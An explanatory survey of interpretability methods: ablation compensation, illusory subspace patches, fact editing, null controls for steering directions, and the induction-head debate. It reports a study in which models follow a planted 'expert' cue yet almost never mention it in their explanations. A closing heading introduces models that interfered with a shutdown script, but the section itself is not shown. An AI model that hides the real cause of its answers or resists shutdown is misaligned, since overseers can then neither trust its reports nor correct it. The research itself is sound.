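"Backup" suggests a spare part that switches on after a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were responding to the ablated part all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in these neurons by degrees. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal alone, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 swaps it for the opposite value. For a later part of the network, they propose that

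contribution to the right verdict = b + γλ

where b and γ are constants for that part. With invented values b = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the part contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 at the midpoint, and 2.0 after a full swap. An experiment with only the first and last doses would seem to show a backup waking up, although the part followed the same rule throughout. A true switch would stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then rise.

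Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the results at three doses and used them to predict the results at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, which also fits this account somewhat better than the idea that they were dormant spares.

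This is good evidence against a sharp switch in the parts tested, but other smooth curves could also fit the results at intermediate doses. Most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from parts selected because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. The two accounts differ on why compensation happens, but on both, a small drop after an ablation understates what the ablated part was contributing.

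Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation is still useful for finding important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and tend to rank near the top even when ablation greatly underestimates their effects. The ranking is less reliable near the cut-off, because other components compensate more fully for some ablations than for others.

### A patch through a dormant path

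Compensation makes an important part look unimportant. Patching a single direction can produce the opposite error. The researcher keeps most of the base run's activation and replaces only its score along a direction v of length 1:

patched activation = base + (source score − base score) × v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the answer through a path that the model never uses on the data. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers and the output is the second. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0), so the output is 0 in both runs. The first number distinguishes the two inputs without affecting the output, and the second never varies.

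Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2:

- The source scores 1/√2 along v and the base scores −1/√2, so the difference is √2.
- Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
- The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

The inputs differed in the first number, and patching along the diagonal transferred that difference to the second number. Patching the first number alone gives (1, 0) and patching the second alone gives (−1, 0). The output is 0 in both cases, and also when the whole activation is replaced. A researcher who tried only the diagonal would conclude that it carries the information that determines the output, even though the output doesn't depend on the input.

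In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 internal numbers pass through a matrix that produces only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the internal space have no effect on the MLP's output. A search for the most effective direction can combine one of these dimensions with one that rarely varies. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on Mary-and-John sentences to find a direction that carries the order of the first two names. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer.

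| What they patched | Share of the logit difference removed | Sentences in which the model switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in that stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

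A share above 100% means that the patched model on average prefers the wrong name. Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the logit difference, while patching the entire MLP slightly helped the right answer. Removing the ignored part of the direction, which can't change anything by itself, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov's example shows why these two comparisons are needed, and both count against the MLP direction. The direction in the residual stream easily passes the first comparison.

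In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the second comparison can reject a correct explanation. They use Makelov's toy network, which turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. Everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. With x = 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, patching the third number gives the expected output of 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that the output ignores and patch again, the output is only 1.8.

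Their calculation uses a vector of the wrong length. Removing the part of the direction that the network ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. Rescaling the vector gives an output of 5, so the correct direction passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the problem worse. The illusory direction also passes after rescaling. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so removing the ignored part always leaves that direction. The example therefore can't show whether the comparison is reliable.

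More broadly, they object that a direction the model really uses can overlap with the dimensions that the next matrix ignores. The activations that real inputs produce vary along many directions, and nothing in training forces this variation to avoid those dimensions. They also regard the MLP direction as a failure to find any structure, because it switched the answer in only 4.2% of sentences. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

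Both sides accept that a patch can work through a path that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues call such a path a fact about the network and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components represents the signal, as their patches would suggest. They also accept that, in the toy network, their distinction between faithful and illusory directions depends partly on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the axes swaps the two. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

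The 46.7% supports the claim that patching this direction can change the answer. The −8% for the whole MLP is strong evidence against the further claim that GPT-2 small uses the direction to handle ordinary sentences, unless another part of the same MLP normally cancels the direction's effect. A researcher who makes that further claim would have to demonstrate the cancellation.

### Activations the model never produces

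The toy network can only produce activations of the form (x, 0, x), so both patches create unnatural activations. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5), and patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1). Only the patch along the illusory direction is misleading. It changes the second number from its usual 0 to 2, and the output depends on that number. Patching the third number means that the first no longer matches it, but the output ignores the first number.

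*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) draws the same distinction for networks in general. It calls an edited activation divergent if the network never produces it for the kind of input the edit is meant to imitate. A hidden pathway is any part of the network that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but affects behaviour after an edit. Divergence can be harmless, but a hidden pathway can undermine a claim about how the model normally works.

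The definition refers to the kind of input because an activation can be natural in one context and unnatural in another. If a researcher edits a sentence's activation to indicate that "John" came first, the result should resemble activations from sentences in which "John" came first. Checking that each number stays between its usual minimum and maximum is not enough, because a value inside that range may still be one the component never produces, as with mean ablation.

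An ablation meant to remove a signal can also add one. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Setting it to 5 removes the difference, but setting it to 0 moves it far past the value for "false". On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, this is a dose of −5 for a true statement and +5 for a false one, so the same edit could damage the answer to the true statement and strengthen the answer to the false one. Their simple rule also stops working at such doses, because later parts of the model respond less and less beyond a full swap.

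Rushing and Nanda saw a related problem in a small model, Pythia-160M. Zero-ablating a head that helped the right token could raise that token's logit, and only the final LayerNorm was left to respond. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding LayerNorm fixed, or patching only the path under study. When Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm fixed, the effects of the backup heads still grew by about 80% as much, so LayerNorm does not explain most of the compensation in their experiment.

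The most direct check is to collect activations from many real inputs of the intended kind and compare the edited activation's distance from its nearest neighbours with the real activations' distances from theirs. A large distance is a warning but not a refutation, as (1, 0, 5) shows. The researcher then has to follow the edit forward and look for later components that respond in ways they never do on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues did this for the MLP direction and found that, after the patch, the MLP wrote strongly along the direction that shifts the late heads' attention between the names, a route that is normally dormant.

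### Changing a fact without finding where it is stored

Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model there. If tracing points to layer 6 and an edit to layer 6 makes the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the edit seems to confirm the tracing. The edit would be better evidence if edits elsewhere in the model failed.

One common method changes a layer's weight matrix W by adding the product of two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input activation x, the layer's new output is

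W′x = Wx + (b · x) a

The researcher chooses b so that b · x is large for the Eiffel Tower and near zero for other subjects, and chooses a to raise the score of "Rome". Suppose that W holds no information about the tower, and that other layers put "Paris" ahead of "Rome" by 4 points. If b · x is 1 and a adds 6 points to "Rome", then "Rome" leads by 2 points after the edit, so the edit succeeds even though the edited layer never stored the fact.

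*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) observes that many studies validate a location by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes. According to the paper, a successful edit by itself leaves three things open: whether edits work better where the tracing effect is stronger, whether editing that component is necessary to change the behaviour, and whether it is the best place to edit. Answering them requires edits at other sites too. In these invented results, tracing means denoising one layer at a time:

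| Layer | Share of the answer that tracing restores | Edits that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 94% |
| 12 | 0.30 | 93% |
| 18 | 0.05 | 95% |

A researcher who edited only layer 6 would report 94% success as confirmation. But in the other rows, edits succeed equally well where tracing finds almost nothing, so the 94% is not evidence about where the fact is stored. Makelov and colleagues cite a real result of this kind from *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which found that such edits work whether or not the edited weights contain the fact. They suggest this happens because a patch along one direction corresponds approximately to an edit of this form, so the edit, like the patch, can work by activating a dormant path.

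The tracing result is also ambiguous, because layer 6's clean activation includes information from earlier layers, and one of those layers may have retrieved the fact.

Where the original fact is stored may not matter for changing one answer, but it matters a great deal for deleting the fact. In the example above, the other layers still favour "Paris" by 4 points. If a differently worded question lowers b · x to 0.5, the edit adds only 3 points to "Rome", and the model answers "Paris" again.

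## Building a control for the specific variable claimed

In the invented editing results, the edits to layers 12 and 18 were a control for the edit to layer 6, because they kept the procedure and changed only the layer. A claim about a variable needs a similar comparison. Suppose adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, and the researcher says this is because the direction carries the decision to refuse. Readers need to know how often the model would refuse if the same procedure were used with a direction unrelated to refusing.

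A null control supplies that figure by keeping the procedure and removing or randomising the thing under test. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, a single-author preprint, defines the part of an effect that belongs to the variable as

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

where Δ is the measured effect, I_C is the intervention on the variable C, and I₀ is the same intervention without C's identity. In the refusal example, the model declined 38% of requests with v and 3% with random directions, a difference of 35 points. If a stricter control produced refusals on 30% of requests, the specificity would be only 8 points, although v would have done exactly the same thing.

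The table orders the common controls from weakest to strictest.

| Control | What stays the same | Rival explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Prompts and metric | Any edit of this size has this effect |
| Random component | Number of components | The chosen components sit in more sensitive layers |
| Random component of the same layer and kind | Also the depth, and the split between heads and MLPs | The chosen components matter for text in general |
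| Random direction matched to the activations' covariance | Length, and the directions in which activations usually vary | The fitting procedure finds effective directions whatever the labels mean |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | Data, layer and fitting procedure | The two edits differ in size, or the variable goes together with another one |

### Controls for components

A comparison with the unedited model can mislead even when the real effect is large. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's output towards or away from a category labelled "social". At one strength, steering in a random direction lowered the category's share by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with the random direction, steering towards the category raised its share by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with the unedited model, the changes were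 +17.1 and −24.4 points, so the model seems easier to steer towards the category under the first comparison but away from it under the second. The study used only one random direction, and another might have shifted the output differently.

For a claim about attention heads, the researcher can ablate randomly chosen heads as a control. Huang selected the five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered most for a copying task. On new examples, ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. Across 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029. But four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, where ablation could affect all later layers. Huang therefore drew another 1,000 sets with as many heads from each layer as the selected set. Their average was 0.051, so depth does not explain the result.

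Those heads might still matter for any task, not just copying. To test this, Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on simple addition. The difference was 0.139, against 0.011 for random heads, but about 8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078), and 27% did in a larger rerun. There is strong evidence that these heads matter more than their neighbours, but only weak evidence that they matter for copying in particular.

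Matching a control by layer can fail when a layer has too few heads outside the group under test. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studies heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences in a model's reasoning. These heads are more common in late layers, so for every k of them that the researchers ablated in a layer, they ablated k other heads from the same layer as a control. When they ablated 512 heads, some late layers didn't have enough other heads. If 60% of a layer's heads belonged to the group under test, the control also needed 60% of the layer's heads, so the two sets shared a fifth of the layer.

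### Controls for directions

The refusal test's comparison with random directions of the same length is easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to nearly every direction the model uses. A better control draws random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, which favours directions in which real activations vary.

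A shuffled-label control goes further by repeating the procedure that produced the real direction. Suppose the researcher has pairs of harmful and harmless requests and computes v as the average difference within pairs. For the control, they swap the labels in about half of the pairs, chosen at random, compute the average again, rescale it to the length of v, and steer with it. The procedure is the same, but the labels no longer indicate which request was harmful. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks apply the same idea to probes.

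*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) ran controls of this kind on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. On new questions, the real directions shifted the probability of the relevant answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while each kind of control averaged close to zero. But Raj also compared each real direction's effect with the 97.5th percentile of the effects of 20 control directions. The real direction exceeded that threshold in 96% of 109 settings against random directions of the same length, and in only 72.5% against shuffled-label directions.

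Shuffled-label directions can have an average effect of zero and still be hard to beat, because some point partly along the real direction and others partly against it, so their effects cancel in the average. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this overlap for a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from going along with users' mistakes. Of 320 shuffled-label directions, 25.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one.

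The rescaling step is partly responsible. Suppose ten pairs all differ by exactly (1, 0). Swapping the labels in four of them leaves an average of (0.2, 0), and rescaling this to length 1 gives (1, 0), the original direction. Real pairs differ in other ways too, so the overlap is usually partial. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is about

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference within pair i, u is the real direction with length 1, and rms is the square root of the average square. The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them need not reduce the overlap. In the Qwen3-14B test, A was 0.61 and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58.

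Luo and colleagues scaled every edit to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts equally. The real direction then had a larger effect than all 320 random directions, but four shuffled directions had a larger effect than the real one, so it failed their strict threshold (an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against a required 0.01). All four had a cosine above 0.8 with the real direction. A near copy of a direction that works as well as the original is poor evidence against the original, so Luo and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the cosines alongside the p-value. They also showed that a direction can pass their tests, using one for switching from English to French that passed in both models they tried. It no longer passed in either model when they relaxed the statistical assumptions slightly.

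### Testing whether an explanation reuses a cue

Eftekharizadeh used such controls to test whether a model, when it explains an answer, reuses whatever caused that answer. The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A sentence before each question stated that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was, for example, (C). The option named was always wrong. This cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B, compared with the same questions without it.

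The model then had to continue the text "Why did you choose (C)? Because". Qwen3-1.7B mentioned the expert as a reason in 1.8% of cases, Llama-3.2-3B in 0.4% and Qwen3-8B in 6.4%. The omission is consistent with two explanations. The model may generate a plausible reason from the question and the answer alone, or it may use the cue without mentioning it.

To test for hidden use, Eftekharizadeh made a second version of each prompt in which the expert named another wrong option, for example (D), while the answer to be explained remained (C). If the explanation depends on the cue, giving the model the internal state from the (D) version should move its explanation towards what it would write with the (D) cue. The main measure of this movement is

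Δ = Σ(p* − p)u / Σ(p′ − p)u

where p is the probability of each possible first token of the explanation in the unedited run, p* is its probability after the edit, and p′ is its probability when the prompt itself contains the other cue. The weight u is the change in the token's log-probability between the two prompts. A Δ of 0 means no movement towards the other cue's explanation, and 1 means as much movement as rewriting the cue would cause.

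Eftekharizadeh ranked 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B by their effect on the first token of the explanation. The top 24 had 2.42 times the effect of random sets matched on layer and kind. On a separate group of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, and the effect was 0.57 times its standard deviation. Eftekharizadeh had required the ratio to be at least 2 and the effect to be at least 2 standard deviations.

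The method found a strong effect in earlier work with a different cue, where the top 24 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer itself, 2.85 times as much as matched random sets. But scoring the whole sequence instead of a single position reduced that ratio to 1.28, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The failure on explanations is therefore weak evidence about which components carry the cue, because the method may not be sensitive enough to find them.

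**Transport.** The next test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. Δ was 0.194 when the donor run's prompt contained the original cue, and 0.189 with a counterfactual donor, whose cue named the other option. The average, about 0.19, is the generic effect of inserting donor activations, so the first result alone is not evidence that the activations carried the cue into the explanation. Only the difference between the two (counterfactual minus original, −0.005) could reflect which option the expert had named.

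Even the generic effect came mostly from a mistake. In this early run on 40 questions, the two prompts had different lengths, so the patch put activations from words in the cue onto words in the question. Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The difference between the donors was then −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

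The paper's main text describes the generic effect as "clearly nonzero" after this correction, but the appendix gives −0.0051 with an interval from −0.050 to 0.035, which includes zero. The clear generic effect (−0.053) came from a sham donor in which the expert recommended "(Z)", an option that did not exist, so an odd donor can move the output without carrying the cue. With the correction, the patch had no detectable effect of either kind, but this result does not rule out a cue-specific difference of a few percent.

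### A direction that shuffled labels largely reproduced

The last kind of evidence was a direction that predicts which option the expert named. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activation under one cue from the activation under the other and modelled the difference as

h(D) − h(C) ≈ β_D − β_C

with one β for each option letter, estimated from many questions. The direction for this pair of cues is β_D − β_C, rescaled to length 1. On questions left out of the fitting, this model explained about 95% of the variation in the differences in Llama-3.2-3B (R² = 0.95), and 94% and 97% in the two Qwen models.

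Eftekharizadeh chose the layer with the best R² before trying any edits. This avoids choosing a layer because an edit happened to work there, but it favours early layers that hold a nearly literal copy of the cue. The chosen layers were 2 and 3.

One edit erased the activation's score along the direction, at the last token before the model gives its answer. The other replaced the score with its value under the other cue. Erasing had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where Eftekharizadeh repeated the controls with three random seeds:

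| Direction erased | Effect (Δ) | Size of the edit, relative to the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.0028 | 1 |
| Matched to the activations' covariance | −0.0010 to −0.0003 | About 1.9 |
| Fitted to shuffled labels | 0.0017 to 0.0022 | 0.83 to 1.04 |

The real direction clearly beat the covariance-matched control under all three seeds, so with that control alone, the effect would have looked specific to the cue. But the shuffled-label directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

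Eftekharizadeh had fixed the criterion for success before analysing the test questions. The real direction's effect must have an interval that excludes zero, and the result must also pass two gates:

- *Gate A.* Let R be the size of the control's effect divided by the size of the real one. The upper end of the 95% interval for R must be below 0.50.
- *Gate B.* The interval for the control's effect must lie between −0.10 and 0.10.

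The Llama-3.2-3B result failed Gate A against shuffled labels, where the upper end of the interval reached 1.00. It passed Gate B, as did every other result in the study. Gate B's limit is about 36 times the largest real effect, so almost no result here could have failed it.

The 0.50 in Gate A is a judgement, and the plain specificity formula gives a slightly more favourable result. The real direction's effect was larger than the shuffled direction's by 0.0011 under two of the three seeds, where the intervals excluded zero, and by 0.0007 under the third, where the interval included zero. So a small part of the effect may depend on the cue.

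The shuffled control may also retain some of the cue, as in the work by Luo and colleagues. Differences among at most seven options span at most six dimensions, and the high R² means that most of the variation between the paired activations lies in those dimensions. A shuffled direction is a mixture of these differences, so it should lie mostly in the same dimensions, and erasing it can remove some information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh checked the sizes of the edits and how shuffling changed the set of option pairs, but neither check measures this overlap. The 61% to 76% is a good reason not to claim that the effect is specific to the cue, but it does not show that that much of the effect is unrelated to the cue.

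The effects were smaller in the Qwen models. In Qwen3-1.7B, neither edit had a detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the score had a detectable effect of 0.0001, or about 0.01% of the effect that rewriting the cue would have.

### Checking the size of each edit

Two directions of the same length can produce edits of different sizes. Erasing a unit vector v from an activation h removes (h · v)v, so the size of the edit is |h · v|. If h is (10, 1), erasing (1, 0) makes an edit of size 10, and erasing (0, 1) makes an edit of size 1. The edit that replaces the score has a different size, |(h(D) − h(C)) · v|.

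An edit may have a weak effect only because it is small. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied a Mamba model, which processes text without attention, on the task of tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. Erasing the direction a linear probe had found lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. But the activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the edit had removed very little. Erasing all the directions from which a linear probe could read the answer destroyed nearly all of the model's performance.

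In Eftekharizadeh's study, the audit strengthens the main negative result, because the shuffled-label edits in Llama-3.2-3B were about as large as the real ones. However, it weakens the comparison in Qwen3-8B, where the erasing edits were 1.5 to 1.7 times as large for shuffled labels as for the real direction, and 3.3 to 3.5 times as large for the covariance-matched control. The controls' stronger effects in that model may therefore come from edit size alone.

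A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion, passing both gates under every seed and against both controls. Replacing the score along the real direction had an effect of 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075). But the real edit was about twelve times as large as the covariance-matched edits, and the shuffled-label edits were only 36% to 39% as large as the real one. The shuffled-label edits produced 16% to 23% of the real effect. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, shuffled-label edits as large as the real one would have produced roughly 40% to 65% of its effect, and the model would probably have failed Gate A. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without adjusting it and says that the imbalance prevents a clean causal interpretation.

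This imbalance is hard to avoid with the replacement edit, because the edit's size is the difference between the two cues along v, which is usually larger for directions that track the cue. A follow-up could scale the control edits up to the same size, but this would push the activations to values that neither cue produces.

Llama-3.2-1B also produced a positive result that did not replicate on the test questions. On the questions set aside for final design choices, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035, and neither control had a detectable effect. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

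### Why a failed control leaves the claim open

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the study did not establish that explanations use the cue, which is weaker than concluding that they don't. The edit changed one direction at one token in an early layer. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could read the cue again while producing the explanation. It could also represent the cue in a form that this direction doesn't capture.

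Jiang's experiments show that a conclusion of "absent" can be badly wrong. After erasing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. The edit had not removed the information, so a small effect on the task was not evidence that the model didn't need it. Jiang then removed one direction after another, as Elazar and colleagues had done, until no linear probe succeeded. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

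The direct evidence about explanations is also very limited. The largest effect of the recovered direction was 0.28% of the effect of rewriting the cue, and the edits almost never changed the model's written explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 99% of the measurements on written explanations were exactly zero. The four models have 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a larger model may behave differently. On questions where the model had resisted the cue, it also had to justify an answer it hadn't chosen.

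Even the result that passed has another problem, because the comparison changes both the option named and whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining. An expert who names (C) agrees with that answer and one who names (D) disagrees, so the model might respond only to the disagreement. Shuffling the labels and matching the edits can't separate the two variables, because they change together in every question. Comparing experts who name (B) and (D) would keep the disagreement constant, but then neither cue would be the cause of the answer (C). *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) deals with a similar confound by reassigning the letters of the answer options, so that an answer's meaning is no longer tied to its letter.

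## Designing an experiment that separates rival explanations

When two variables always change together, as they did in Eftekharizadeh's questions, controls can't separate them. The researcher has to find or build cases in which the rival explanations predict different results, as in the table of rivals for the refusal direction. Researchers have tried to do this in two disputes, one about which attention heads let a model learn from examples in its prompt, and the other about why some models interfered with a script that would have shut them down.

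### Two kinds of head that could explain in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt to do better on what follows, without any change to its weights. For example, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, up:" may answer "down". Researchers have proposed two kinds of attention head as the explanation.

An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A and A occurs again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the score for B as the next token. It finds that B by using information from a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came just before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only the repetition can help the model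 predict the next token. They suggest that in larger models these heads also match similar tokens, which would let them continue more abstract patterns.

A function-vector (FV) head carries information about the task as a whole. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task such as "give the opposite", and adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, scored heads for this role with a procedure from earlier work:

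1. Average the head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts ("hot: small, big: cold"), so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert the average from step 1 into a run on a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the model's score for the right answer rises.

### How the case for induction heads was built

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Lower loss means better prediction. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads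 appeared in the same period. In one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, the difference never grew much.

They also changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key. This gives a head the information that normally comes from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

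Unusually, the paper grades its own evidence for each kind of model. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
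| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No grade |

The last cell is empty because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They also named a rival explanation for the timing. Models might learn at that point to combine information across layers, which would make both induction heads and other helpful mechanisms possible. The one-layer result counts somewhat against this, because a one-layer model can't combine information across layers. But the altered keys would help any mechanism that needs to know the previous token, not just induction.

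### Ablating one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt compared FV heads and induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated. In most models, FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high for FV score.

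This correlation is enough to make the results of an ordinary ablation misleading. Pythia 6.9B, for example, has 1,024 heads, so about 20 count as FV heads. A researcher who ablates the top 10% of heads by induction score removes about 100, and a typical FV head would be among them. If the model then does worse, the researcher may attribute the drop to the loss of induction when it was caused by the loss of FV heads.

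Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, and mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads. Ablating FV heads did the most damage, followed by induction heads and then random heads. The gap between FV and induction heads narrowed as they ablated more heads.

They then repeated the experiment with "exclusion", which meant skipping any head in the top 2% by FV score when ablating the top induction heads, and any in the top 2% by induction score when ablating the top FV heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads then did about as little damage as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads and leaving induction heads intact still did a lot of damage. Most of the apparent effect of induction heads had therefore come from heads that also scored highly as FV heads. The result does not hold at every size, because the two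 kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model.

The comparison favours FV heads in one respect, because the FV score already measures a head's effect on tasks with examples, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, but heads that help with one such task will often help with others.

Even so, the null result for induction heads was not guaranteed. The FV score uses a head's average output, and averaging largely cancels out the details of individual prompts. A head that helped by copying particular tokens could therefore get a low FV score. If there had been many such heads, ablating them should have lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did.

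The experiment also can't show whether the heads that rank in the top 2% on both scores help through induction, function vectors, or both, because exclusion leaves them intact.

### Two measures that gave opposite answers

The accuracy on tasks with examples, called few-shot accuracy, is not what Olsson and colleagues had measured. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations with exclusion again and measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, the order reversed:

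| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Difference in loss between early and late tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing FV heads | Little more damage than random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | More damage |
| FV heads, sparing induction heads | Much more damage | Less damage |

This pattern is called a double dissociation. Few-shot accuracy alone can't rule out the possibility that FV heads are simply more important to the model, so that removing them harms everything. A second measure on which removing induction heads does more harm would rule that out. As models grow, however, the gap in few-shot accuracy widens while the gap in loss shrinks, so the evidence for two separate roles is weaker in the largest models.

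The two measures probably disagree because ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. After induction heads formed, the model got better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Literal copying helps with repeated text, but it can't produce "down" in the example about opposites, because that word isn't in the prompt.

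Much of the original conclusion still holds. Induction heads do contribute to in-context learning on the measure that Olsson and colleagues chose, and the evidence is strong for small attention-only models. The mistake was to extend the conclusion to few-shot accuracy in larger models. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning, but many later researchers used the term for both.

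Induction heads may also matter during training. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, and many heads that became FV heads had high induction scores at first. Induction may therefore help a model learn function vectors, although these heads might simply have several functions. Ablating heads in a finished model cannot distinguish between these explanations, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training.

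Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction during training instead. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters and mixed short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the ordinary text. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot results did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on 19 tasks similar to those that Yin and Steinhardt used. That model also had the higher early peaks in induction, so the comparison at this size does not really test the effect of strengthening induction. The copied sequences also replaced some ordinary text, which could have cancelled out a benefit.

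When Sabry and Belz ablated heads with high induction scores in that model, its average score fell by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% when they ablated random heads. This may not contradict the finding that induction heads matter little at this size, because they selected heads by induction score alone and so may have removed FV heads too. Checking this would require repeating the comparison without ablating FV heads. Their measurements are also noisy, since ablating random heads in the smallest model raised its score by 17%.

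### Why some models interfered with a shutdown script

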